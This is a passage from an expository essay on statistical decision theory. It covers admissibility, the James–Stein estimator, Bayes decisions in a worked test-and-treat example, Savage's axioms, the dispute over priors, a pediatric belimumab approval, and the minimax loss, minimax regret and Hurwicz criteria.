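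In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) found an exact link between admissible rules and Bayes decisions that needs almost no conditions. They allow priors to include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Roughly, a rule is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes decision for such a prior that gives every state some weight, however tiny.

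For most practical purposes, the gap is small. Wald observed that in applied problems people can often restrict the states to a bounded range. If the laboratory knows that μ is between 0 and 100, reporting X is no longer admissible, because replacing every reading above 100 with 100 brings the estimate closer to μ.

### Acting as if one had a prior

The theorem is awkward for anyone who wants to avoid priors altogether. A doctor who refuses to put a probability on illness, but treats only after a positive result, makes the same choices as a doctor who puts it somewhere between 2.7% and 50%. A doctor whose choices don't match any probability of illness must be using a dominated rule.

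But a decision maker can act as if they had a prior without having one. The weights in the proof come from the geometry of the risk set, and the proof does not connect them with evidence about the patient. They could equally express how much the decision maker cares about each state. Kasy compares the states to people in welfare economics, and the prior to the weight a government gives to each person's welfare. Any efficient policy is the best one for some set of weights, but this does not determine which weights are fair.

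An observer cannot infer the weights from the doctor's decisions without knowing the losses, because a low probability of a very bad outcome can lead to the same rule as a higher probability of a milder one. If both losses for an ill patient were twice as large, "treat if positive" would be a Bayes decision for probabilities of illness between about 1.4% and 33%.

The theorem also applies to only one decision problem at a time. Suppose identical twins either both have an inherited illness or are both healthy. One twin's doctor never treats, and the other's always does. Each rule is admissible on its own, but their total risk is 12 if the twins are ill and 1 if they are healthy. If both doctors treated only after a positive test result, the totals would fall to 5.6 and 0.4. The two doctors are acting on incompatible priors about the same fact, but this fault is visible only when their losses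 are added together.

Kasy finds the complete class theorem a more convincing argument for the Bayesian approach than Savage's kind of argument from consistent preferences, because admissibility is hard to reject while the independence axiom is open to dispute. This seems right, but the argument from the theorem still relies partly on independence, even though it assumes less than Savage's. Risk is an average of losses over the possible data, and the case for averaging utilities over known chances rests on that axiom.

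### Ignoring the data

Admissibility can be a very weak recommendation. Suppose the laboratory reports a level of 5 for every patient, without looking at the measurement. If μ happens to be 5, this rule has no error. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson give a short proof in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that the rule is admissible. A rule that dominated it would also need zero risk when μ is 5, so in that state it would have to report 5 with certainty. But under a normal distribution, any set of readings that has zero probability when μ is 5 also has zero probability for every other μ. The dominating rule would then report 5 with certainty in every state, so it would be the same rule.

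"Never treat" is similarly admissible because it is the only rule with no risk for healthy patients. If the laboratory takes ten independent measurements, reporting only the first is inadmissible, even though "never treat" is admissible and uses no measurements at all. Reporting only the first has a risk of 1, while reporting the average of all ten has a risk of 0.1 in every state.

### The James–Stein estimator

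Requiring admissibility can also rule out methods that almost everyone uses. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate p unrelated quantities and has one measurement of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. Each measurement could be a sample mean, rescaled to have this variance. The obvious method is to estimate each quantity by its own measurement. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, the risk of this method is p, whatever the true values are.

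Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that the obvious estimate is admissible for one or two quantities but inadmissible for three or more. He had not expected this, and thanked two colleagues who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible". A few years later, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula that does better. It multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

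estimate of quantity i = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) × Xᵢ,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of all p measurements. If there are ten measurements and their squares add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so a measurement of 3 becomes an estimate of 1.8.

Errors make the measurements, taken together, spread out too far from zero. On average, their squares add up to p more than the squares of the true values do. Pulling them all in introduces some bias but reduces the random error by more. James and Stein considered every factor of the form 1 − b/‖X‖² and showed that for three or more quantities the risk is

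p − [2(p − 2)b − b²] × E(1/‖X‖²),

where E stands for the expected value. The term in square brackets is positive for any b between 0 and 2(p − 2), and is largest when b = p − 2. With only two quantities it would be −b², so this kind of shrinking could not help.

The gain is largest when all the true values are zero. The risk is then 2, compared with p for the obvious estimate, so with ten quantities it falls from 10 to 2. The risk rises towards p as the true values move away from zero, but never reaches it. The statistician can instead shrink towards any set of guesses fixed in advance, and the gain is large if the guesses are good. James and Stein also found that an improvement is possible for many non-normal error distributions, and for some losses that grow more slowly than the total squared error.

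The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. When ‖X‖² is less than p − 2, the factor is negative and turns positive measurements into negative estimates. Replacing negative factors with zero gives a better rule. Vassend and colleagues nevertheless think that statisticians can reasonably use the original formula, because it is simple and its risk is close to that of the known rules that dominate it. An inadmissible rule can thus be quite good, and much more useful than an admissible rule such as "always report 5".

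### A test with baseball players

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the method on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the proportion of attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. They converted the averages to a scale on which the errors had a variance of about 1, then shrank them towards the group average instead of towards zero. This cut each player's distance from the group average by 79%.

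The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages, about 3.5 times the 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He batted .400 early on and .346 over the rest of the season, but the method predicted only .290.

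The improvement here is not very surprising, because professional players have broadly similar abilities and luck matters a lot over 45 attempts, so an average of .400 in April is probably partly luck. Stein's theorem is much stranger, because it applies even when the quantities have nothing in common. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a statistician estimates the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago together with the 18 batting averages. The expected total error is still lower. But if 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method lowers this figure towards the group average of about 27%. If the statistician records the 60% of domestic cars instead, the method lowers that figure too, so the two estimates add up to less than 100%.

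### Why adding the losses matters

The guarantee covers only the total expected squared error. As Stein noted, someone who wants to know just one of the quantities gains nothing from the others, and the estimate of that one can become much worse. Suppose there are 100 quantities, of which one is 10 and the rest are 0. The squares of the measurements add up to about 200, so each measurement is multiplied by about one half. The expected squared error for each of the 99 zeros falls from 1 to about 0.25, for a total of about 25. But the estimate of the large quantity is now about 5 instead of 10, which raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 25. The total over all 100 quantities still falls from 100 to about 50.

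When the errors are added together, many small gains can offset one large loss. If the loss were the largest single error instead of the sum, Stein thought little or no improvement might be possible. Whether to add the errors therefore depends on how the estimates will be used. A league that wants good predictions overall may accept a poor one for Clemente, but a team about to sign him should not. Efron and Morris offered a compromise that limits how far each estimate can move from the player's own average. One version predicted .334 for Clemente and had a slightly lower total error than full shrinkage.

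Vassend and colleagues conclude that the choice between total and separate accuracy is a practical one that evidence alone cannot settle. They also point out a tension with Bayesian reasoning. If someone's prior treats the quantities as unrelated, the expected total loss splits into a separate sum for each quantity, and the best estimate of a batting average does not depend on the data about cars.

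The tension is less serious than it looks, because Stein's theorem is about the obvious estimate, which is not a Bayes decision for any prior. Someone with a separate normal prior for each quantity shrinks each measurement towards the value they expected. Their estimates are the unique Bayes decision for the whole set of quantities, so no rule can dominate them, however many quantities there are.

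## Choosing with a probability for each state

Dominance eliminated only one of the four rules in the test-and-treat example. To choose among the other three, the doctor can use a prior. Suppose clinic records show that 10% of similar patients have the illness. The expected loss of each rule is then 0.1 times its risk for an ill patient plus 0.9 times its risk for a healthy one:

| Rule | Calculation | Expected loss |
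|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 | 1.00 |
| Always treat | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.10 |
| Treat if positive | 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Treat if negative | 0.1 × 9.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 1.64 |

A Bayes decision is the action or rule with the lowest expected loss under a given prior. Here it is "treat if positive", whose expected loss is less than half that of the best rule that ignores the test.

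### Before the data or after them

Doctors would usually wait for the test result, update the probability of illness, and then choose an action, rather than compare whole rules in advance. The probability that a patient is ill and tests positive is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that a patient is healthy and tests positive is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The posterior probability of illness after a positive result is therefore 0.09/0.27 = 1/3. After a negative result it is 0.01/0.73, or about 1.4%.

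| Result | Probability of result | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.27 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Negative | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.14 |

The doctor should treat after a positive result and not after a negative one, which is the same rule as before. The two routes agree in general, because they add up the same numbers in a different order. The expected loss of a rule d before the data is

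Σₛ P(s) R(s, d) = Σₛ Σₓ P(s) P(x | s) L(d(x), s).

The product P(s) P(x | s) is the probability that the state is s and the result is x, so it equals P(x) P(s | x). If we substitute this and sum over the states first, the expected loss becomes

Σₓ P(x) × [Σₛ P(s | x) L(d(x), s)].

The term in square brackets is the posterior expected loss of the action that the rule assigns to result x. Changing that action does not affect the terms for other results, so the total is smallest when the rule assigns each result the action with the lowest posterior expected loss given that result. In the example, the total is 0.27 × 1.33 + 0.73 × 0.14, which is 0.46 again.

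The argument holds only if the decision maker can choose a separate action for each result. If a clinic has enough of the drug for only a fifth of its patients, treating patients with one result may leave too little for those with another, so the clinic has to compare whole rules. A result with zero probability under the prior is a minor exception, because a rule can assign any action to it without changing the expected loss.

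Waiting for the data to choose an action saves a lot of work. With three actions and ten possible results, someone who has the result compares three expected losses instead of 59,049 rules. People with different losses can also use the same posterior because, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out, its calculation does not refer to any decision problem.

More controversially, this route uses the probability of the observed result under each state but ignores the probabilities of results that did not occur, although the error rates of a conventional hypothesis test depend on them. Statisticians call this the likelihood principle, and Giocoli quotes Savage as saying that he began to take Bayesian statistics seriously only after recognising it.

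### How the choice changes with the prior

Let p be the prior probability of illness. The expected losses of the three admissible rules are:

- never treat: 10p
- treat if positive: 0.2 + 2.6p
- always treat: 1 + p

Never treating and following the test are equally good when p = 1/37 (about 2.7%), and following the test and always treating are equally good when p = 1/2. The slopes of the risk set gave the same limits. Never treating is best when p is below 1/37, following the test is best between the two limits, and always treating is best above 1/2.

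The posterior probabilities show that outside this range, neither test result would change the doctor's decision. If the current probability of illness is q, the expected loss is 1 + q with treatment and 10q without it, so the doctor should treat when q is above 1/9. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness (the probability of being ill divided by the probability of being healthy) by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the prior is 1/37, this raises the odds from 1:36 to 1:8, which is a probability of exactly 1/9. With any lower prior, even a positive result would not justify treatment. A negative result divides the odds by eight, so it lowers a prior of 1/2 to 1/9. With any higher prior, the doctor should treat despite a negative result.

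Two doctors who put the probability of illness at 5% and 40% therefore disagree a lot about the patient but should do the same thing. Just outside the range, using the wrong rule raises the expected loss only slightly. At a prior of 60%, the expected loss is 1.60 for always treating and 1.76 for following the test.

### Savage's case for a single probability

Clinic records can supply the 10% for a familiar illness, but there may be none for a new disease or an unusual patient. Savage argued that a consistent person will still act as if they had a probability.

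*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) traces his theorem to two earlier results. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities from bets. Suppose someone would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a patient is ill, and $80 for one that pays $100 if the patient is healthy. Buying both tickets would cost them $110 and return exactly $100, whether the patient was ill or healthy. A person can avoid such certain losses only if their betting prices obey the rules of probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities. Savage derived both at once, from preferences between actions.

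Savage used seven axioms. The first, the ordering axiom, requires preferences between actions to be complete and transitive. Under the second, the sure-thing principle, if two actions have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, the choice between them should not depend on those shared consequences. Suppose you would rather win $100 if horse A wins a race than if horse B does. If someone adds a $100 prize to both bets in case horse C wins, you should still prefer the bet on A. When the probabilities are known, the sure-thing principle becomes the independence axiom, which Savage himself at first violated in the Allais choices.

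Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the election. Pawitan and Lee object that this example illustrates dominance, because it compares only two actions, buying and not buying. The axiom involves four actions, and requires the preference between one pair to be consistent with the preference between the other. This may be why the principle sounds more obvious in the story than in the Allais choices.

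The next two axioms separate what you believe from what you value. Under the first, if you prefer one consequence to another, you prefer it in every state that matters to you. Under the second, the size of a prize does not affect which event you would rather bet on. If you would rather bet on A than B for $100, you should make the same choice for $200. An observer can then infer from your choice that you think A is more likely.

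The fifth axiom is only that some consequence is better than another. The sixth lets us turn "more likely" into a number by dividing the possibilities into very small pieces. For example, a doctor could compare a bet that a patient is ill with bets on a random draw from 1,000 numbered tickets. If the doctor would rather bet on the illness than on tickets 1 to 99, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 101 than on the illness, the doctor's probability of illness is between 9.9% and 10.1%. The seventh axiom extends the theory to actions with infinitely many possible consequences.

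Savage proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a probability for the states and a bounded utility for the consequences such that the person always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. The probability is unique, and so is the utility, apart from the choice of its zero and unit. The person need not be aware of either. Pawitan and Lee note that the theorem also covers a bet on a race that is already over, as long as the bettor does not know the result. It therefore also applies when the unknown state is whether a patient is already ill.

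A shorter argument works for someone who has already accepted a set of losses. Kasy shows that a prior follows if the person can rank every pair of risk functions, never prefers one that is higher in every state, and satisfies independence. On the graph of risk points, the first and third conditions make the lines of equally good points straight and parallel. The slope of these lines gives the weights of the two states, and the second condition prevents either weight from being negative.

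Neither argument shows that any particular probability is reasonable. A doctor who puts the illness at 1% and one who puts it at 60% can both satisfy every axiom. The axioms are also open to dispute. Someone who knows almost nothing about a disease may be unable to rank every pair of actions, and many people violate the sure-thing principle in the Ellsberg choices, which involve bets with unknown odds.

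### When utilities depend on the state

Savage's claim that the probability is unique relies on his assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. This assumption is doubtful in medicine, because $100 may be worth more to a patient who is ill and has bills to pay than to one who is healthy. Suppose a patient is indifferent between receiving $100 if ill and $100 if healthy. If the money is equally useful in both states, the patient's probability of illness is 1/2. If it is twice as useful in illness, the probability is 1/3. The choice is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which probability is right.

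Expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utilities in that state, and choices reveal only the products. We can therefore double a probability and halve the utilities without changing any decision. In the test-and-treat example, a prior of 10% leads to the same choices as a prior of 20% with these losses:

| Action | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1.125 |
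| Do not treat | 5 | 0 |

Under the new prior, untreated illness contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected loss, the same as under the old one (0.1 × 10). Needless treatment still contributes 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9. Test results do not help to distinguish the two descriptions, because updating multiplies both sets of products by the same factors.

Savage's axiom requires people to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but more money can be better in both states and still be more useful in one. His theory also requires people to rank imaginary actions that give the same consequence in every state. One such action would leave a patient suffering from an untreated illness even in the state where the patient is healthy. It is hard to know what it would mean to prefer such an action to another.

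The doctor can still choose, because the choice depends only on the products of probability and loss. But this weakens the claim that choices alone can reveal what someone believes. To find out whether the doctor's probability is 10% or 20%, we would have to ask the doctor or determine the losses in some other way.

### The dispute over priors

Wald used priors only as a mathematical device, and he thought the solution to a decision problem should not depend on having a prior. Giocoli recounts that Wald's wartime method for stopping an inspection early used Bayes' theorem to update a prior, and that Wald then proved the method could work without one.

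Many later critics have accepted that Bayesian reasoning is consistent but doubted that consistency is enough. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) quotes a 1985 warning from the statistician James Berger, a prominent Bayesian. Berger wrote that a Bayesian analysis may be rational in the sense of the axioms, yet "be terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used". Suppose a doctor believes that 1% of patients have the illness and so never treats, when the true figure is 20%. This doctor breaks none of Savage's axioms but has an average loss of 2, compared with 0.72 for a doctor who follows the test.

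A prior that seems to express no opinion can lead to overconfidence. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) shows this with a flat prior, which gives every possible size of treatment effect equal weight. If the estimated effect is one standard error above zero, which is weak evidence, a flat prior gives a probability of 84% that the true effect is positive. This amounts to offering odds of about 5 to 1, and the paper argues that Bayesians who regularly made such bets would have lost all their money long ago. The flat prior treats enormous effects as just as plausible as small ones, but real effects are often no larger than the standard errors of the studies that measure them.

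A prior that allows for this can change the answer substantially. Suppose the estimated effect of a treatment is two standard errors above zero. A flat prior gives a probability of about 98% that the effect is positive. A normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, gives about 92%, so the chance that the treatment does not help is more than three times as high. Statisticians also disagree about which default prior to use.

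With many unknown quantities, a prior can contain a strong opinion that nobody intended. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) gives an example that we can picture as a health survey. Each person has a known chance of being sampled, and the researcher wants to estimate how common a symptom is in the whole population. A Bayesian might assume that a person's chance of having the symptom is unrelated to their chance of being sampled. Across thousands of people, this assumption amounts to near certainty that the two are uncorrelated, even though it seems harmless for any one person. If sick people are slightly more likely to be sampled, the Bayesian estimate is biased. A standard survey method, which gives more weight to people who were unlikely to be sampled, avoids this bias but has somewhat more random error. Some formal prior would also produce the standard method, but the researcher would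 be choosing that prior for its results, not because they believed it.

Bayesians have several answers. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different priors. In the test-and-treat example, every prior from 2.7% to 50% leads to the same rule, so a doctor who is sure the probability is in that range does not need a more exact figure. If the plausible priors run from 1% to 10%, however, the choice of rule depends on the prior, and sensitivity analysis does not provide a way to choose one.

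Another answer is to elicit a prior from someone who knows the subject. Pawitan and Lee describe a betting game in which John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and Patrick decides whether John must buy or sell the ticket at that price. If John thinks the event has a 25% chance, he should name $25, because Patrick could make him sell too cheaply at a lower price or pay too much at a higher one. The game assumes that the stakes are small, that John has an exact probability in mind, and that he cares equally about winning and losing $100.

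Priors can also come from earlier studies, which are probably the most convincing source when good ones exist. Manski regards Bayesian inference as well motivated when the prior has a credible foundation, but thinks Bayesians have long struggled to explain how to find such a prior. Even with earlier studies, someone has to judge how relevant their data are to the new case.

### A children's drug trial

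In April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved intravenous belimumab for children with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. It had already approved the drug for adults. Lupus is rare in children, and the trial enrolled only 93. After a year, 52.8% of those on belimumab had responded, compared with 43.6% of those on a placebo. According to the FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a set of case studies on rare diseases, the odds ratio was 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.5. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial alone was inconclusive.

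Two much larger trials in adults had found odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.8 at the same dose, with intervals that excluded 1. The FDA asked the company to combine these results with the children's data using a prior with two components. One represented the effect in adults, and the other was sceptical, equivalent to data from a very small number of patients showing no overall effect. A weight between 0 and 1 set the adult component's share of the prior. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards the component that better predicted the children's results, so the adult data count for less if the children respond differently.

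*Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (Pottackal, Travis and colleagues, 2019) reports that the probability of a benefit reached 97.5%, the level the FDA was looking for, only if the adult component had a starting weight of at least 55%. With a starting weight of 40%, the same data would have given a probability below 97.5%. The FDA's reviewers considered 55% reasonable because the disease, the drug levels in the blood and the patients' characteristics were similar in children and adults.

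That judgement seems defensible, and the FDA also considered the lack of any other approved treatment for these children. But the analysis came after the trial, when the reviewers could see how much weight the adult data needed to support the drug before deciding whether that weight was reasonable. The FDA now advises companies to plan such analyses in advance. In draft guidance from January 2026, it also warned against using adult results at full strength, because they could meet the usual standard for success by themselves and outweigh the children's results, whatever those were. The agency often prefers a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty.

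The 97.5% level is a convention carried over from hypothesis testing. With a flat prior, the children's trial alone would give a roughly 82% probability of benefit. Whether that is high enough to justify treating a child depends on how large the benefit might be and how harmful the side effects are, neither of which affects the fixed 97.5% level.

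## Minimax loss and minimax regret

A doctor facing an unfamiliar disease may have no clinic records and no prior they would defend. They can still use the table of risks to guard against the worst case, measured by either loss or regret.

### The largest loss

The minimax loss criterion picks the rule whose worst risk over all states is lowest. Writers who work with utilities call it maximin. In the test-and-treat example, the worst risk is 10 for never treating, 9.2 for treating only if the test is negative, 2.8 for treating only if it is positive and 2 for always treating. The doctor should therefore treat everyone and ignore the test, even though the test is free.

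Treating everyone would remain the minimax rule even with a much better test. Suppose the test missed only one ill patient in a thousand and never gave a false positive. "Treat if positive" would then have a risk of 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 10 = 2.008 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Always treating has a lower worst risk, 2. Compared with "treat if positive", it reduces the risk by 0.008 if the patient is ill and increases it by 1 if the patient is healthy.

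Savage illustrated the same complaint with a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it brings a loss of 1 whatever its condition. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it is not. Someone who minimises the largest loss will replace the ladder however well it does in tests, unless a defective ladder could never pass them. Savage thought this made the criterion untenable for statistics, because the purpose of statistics is to learn from observations.

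### The largest regret

An ill patient has a loss of at least 2 whatever the doctor does. It seems odd to let this unavoidable loss influence the choice, and regret removes it. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same state. The best action has a loss of 2 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, so we subtract 2 from every risk in the first column and nothing from the second:

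| Rule | Expected regret if ill | Expected regret if healthy | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Always treat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treat if positive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treat if negative | 7.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The minimax regret criterion picks the rule whose largest expected regret is lowest. Here it is "treat if positive", with 0.8.

A randomised rule reduces the maximum regret further. Suppose the doctor treats every patient who tests positive, and treats those who test negative with probability w. This is a mixture of "always treat", with weight w, and "treat if positive", with weight 1 − w. Its expected regret is 0.8(1 − w) if the patient is ill and 0.2 + 0.8w if the patient is healthy. Raising w lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at w = 0.375, where both are 0.5. When the unknown fact is the same for everyone,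 such as whether a drug works, treating a fixed share of patients gives the same expected loss as randomising for each patient.

Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found too emotional. The word also suggests that decision makers will eventually learn what they should have done, which they often don't. Savage is usually credited with the minimax regret criterion, but he thought it was Wald's until Wald told him otherwise. In the problems Wald regarded as typical, every state has an action with zero loss, so loss and regret are the same.

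### The game against nature

Wald borrowed the mathematics of worst cases from von Neumann's theory of two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The doctor chooses a rule, an opponent called "nature" chooses the state, and nature's gain equals the doctor's loss or regret. Each player may choose at random, and if nature does, its probabilities for the states have the same form as a prior.

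Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with finitely many options on each side. It states that the lowest worst case the doctor can guarantee equals the highest payment that nature can guarantee:

min over rules of (max over states) = max over priors of (min over rules).

The rules on both sides include the randomised ones, and the quantity in each case is the expected loss or regret.

We can check this for regret. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected regret is 8p for never treating, 0.2 + 0.6p for following the test and 1 − p for always treating. The doctor's best reply is the option with the lowest expected regret. That minimum rises with p to 0.5 at p = 1/2, then falls. The least favourable prior is the one that makes the doctor's best achievable result as bad as possible, so for regret it is p = 1/2.

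A prior of 1/2 also gives a short proof that no rule has a lower worst-case regret than the randomised one. Under this prior, every rule has an expected regret of at least 0.5. A rule's worst-case regret can't be lower than its average over the two states, so it must also be at least 0.5. Statisticians often find minimax rules by guessing a prior, working out its Bayes decision, and checking whether the risk is the same in every state.

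The doctor's lowest achievable expected loss rises with p all the way to p = 1, so the least favourable prior is certainty that the patient is ill. Minimax loss makes no use of the test because a doctor who is already certain learns nothing from it.

Von Neumann's argument for minimax relied on an intelligent opponent who would exploit any mistake, but nature, in the form of a disease for example, is not trying to hurt anyone. Wald acknowledged this. According to Giocoli, he wrote only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature wanted to maximise the risk, because nature's choice is unknown.

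Choosing as if an opponent picked the state of the world can increase expected loss. If 10% of patients are ill, the randomised rule has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.46 for following the test. In 1954, Savage gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person offered this bet would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, but almost anyone would have turned it down and gladly bet the other way.

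### Why chance helps

Randomising never lowers the expected loss of someone with a prior, because an average of several expected losses can't be lower than the lowest of them. But it can lower the worst-case expected loss, as another of Savage's examples shows. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny. A player must guess which kind of coin is the odd one out, and loses 8 for a wrong guess. For a fee of 1, the player may look at one coin first.

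Without looking, the best guarantee is an expected loss of 4, which the player gets by guessing at random between the two kinds. Always looking at coin 1 raises the guaranteed loss to 5, because coin 1 might be the odd one, so the player still has to guess at random and the fee adds 1. A player who instead looks at a coin picked at random and guesses that the odd one is of the other kind is wrong only one time in three, wherever the odd coin is. The expected loss is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67.

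Savage thought this was a reason for the usual preference for random samples. A Bayesian who thought each coin equally likely to be the odd one could look at coin 1 every time and expect the same 3.67. Choosing at random gives that figure without assuming anything about how the coins were numbered.

### Estimating a proportion

In 1951, the statistician Herbert Robbins doubted that minimax rules would interest many statisticians, and pointed to one of the simplest problems in the subject. A treatment succeeds in x of n patients, and the statistician must estimate its true success rate θ under squared loss. The ordinary estimate is x/n. With 100 patients, the minimax estimate is

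(x + 5)/110,

so 90 successes give an estimate of about 0.86 instead of 0.90.

Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias. The variance is 100θ(1 − θ)/110². The bias is (5 − 10θ)/110, and its square is 25(1 − 2θ)²/110², which equals [25 − 100θ(1 − θ)]/110². In the sum, the terms in θ cancel, so the risk is 25/110², or about 0.00207, whatever the true rate is.

The risk of the ordinary estimate is θ(1 − θ)/100. It is highest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.0025, about 21% more than the minimax estimate's risk of 0.00207. It falls as θ moves towards 0 or 1, and is below the minimax estimate's risk when θ is less than about 0.29 or more than about 0.71. At θ = 0.1 it is 0.0009, less than half the minimax estimate's risk.

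Larger samples favor the ordinary estimate even more. With 100,000 patients, the minimax estimate's advantage at θ = 0.5 is only about 0.6%, and the ordinary estimate is better unless θ is between about 0.46 and 0.54. Savage calculated that a person should prefer the ordinary estimate unless they put at least 84% probability on θ being between 0.4 and 0.6, and few people are that sure in advance that a treatment works about half the time.

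The least favourable prior explains the odd behaviour. The minimax estimate for 100 patients is the Bayes decision under a prior equivalent to having already seen five successes and five failures. For 10,000 patients, the prior is equivalent to fifty of each. The doctor therefore acts as if they knew more about the treatment beforehand only because the trial is larger, which no one could defend as a description of real knowledge.

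This example is as much an objection to minimax regret as to minimax loss, though it is often treated as an objection only to the latter. A perfect guess has zero loss for every θ, so regret equals loss. Savage accepted the objection to his own version of the rule and concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb.

### When a rejected option changes the choice

Unlike loss, regret depends on the best available action, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that a new option could therefore reverse a choice between two existing ones, even if nobody wanted the new one.

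Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and the doctor must choose one drug without randomising. At first only drugs A and B are available, and then drug C arrives:

| Drug | Loss, infection 1 | Loss, infection 2 | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 9 |

Without C, the best possible loss is 2 for infection 1 and 0 for infection 2. A has regrets of 0 and 5, and B has regrets of 4 and 0, so the doctor should choose B, which has the smaller worst regret. With C, the best possible loss for infection 1 falls to 0, which adds 2 to the regrets of A and B for that infection. B's worst regret is now 6 and A's is still 5, so the doctor should switch to A, even though the losses from A and B have not changed and the doctor does not prescribe C.

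Randomisation reduces the effect but does not remove it. With only A and B, the doctor should choose A with probability 4/9. Adding C raises that probability to 2/3, even though the doctor should never choose C.

Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. Neither minimax loss nor expected loss can produce such a switch, because a drug's worst loss and expected loss don't depend on which other drugs are available.

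Defenders of minimax regret usually reply that regret measures the distance from the best available choice, so it should depend on which actions are available. Before C existed, the lowest possible loss for infection 1 was 2. With C available it is 0, so B's loss of 6 is now 6 above the best possible result instead of 4. A hospital that compares its doctors' results with the best achievable ones would have reason to care about this change.

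The reply works for someone who wants to limit missed opportunities. It is less convincing from the patient's side, since adding C to the list doesn't change how ill the patient will be after taking B. Minimax regret also gives some power to whoever draws up the list. An analyst who prefers A can favor it by adding a drug that is excellent for infection 1 and terrible for infection 2, knowing that no one will choose that drug.

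Savage instead replied that it would be absurd to claim that minimax regret finds the best action, but that he knew of no one who claimed this. A consistent notion of "best" requires a ranking of actions that does not depend on which other actions are available, and if this ranking also respects the sure-thing principle, the person practically has a prior. Minimax regret is for people who have no prior or do not trust the one they have. In the theory Stoye (2011) presents in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, a choice that changes with irrelevant alternatives is the observable sign that the person perceives ambiguity, which is uncertainty for which no single set of probabilities can be defended.

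### Between the best case and the worst

Also in 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who found minimax loss too gloomy. The decision maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives each action the score

α × (best-case utility) + (1 − α) × (worst-case utility).

The action with the highest score wins. With α = 0, this is maximin.

In the test-and-treat example, we can compute the scores from risks and choose the rule with the lowest. Always treating scores 2 − α, following the test scores 2.8 − 2.6α, and never treating scores 10 − 10α. The doctor should always treat if α is below 1/2, follow the test if α is between 1/2 and 36/37, and never treat if α is higher. Minimizing expected loss with a prior probability of illness of 1 − α gives the same limits, because every rule does worst when the patient is ill and best when the patient is healthy. So 1 − α acts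 as a prior here, although it is supposed to express only the doctor's temperament.

With more than two states the weights no longer work like a prior, because the criterion ignores everything between the extremes. Hurwicz showed that this is hard to avoid. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his theorem, which Hurwicz later tidied up with Kenneth Arrow. It starts from a ranking of actions that meets four conditions:

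- The ranking is transitive, and every action is as good as itself.
- An action that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high.
- Swapping the labels of the states makes no difference.
- If two actions both treat two states alike, merging those states makes no difference to how the actions compare.

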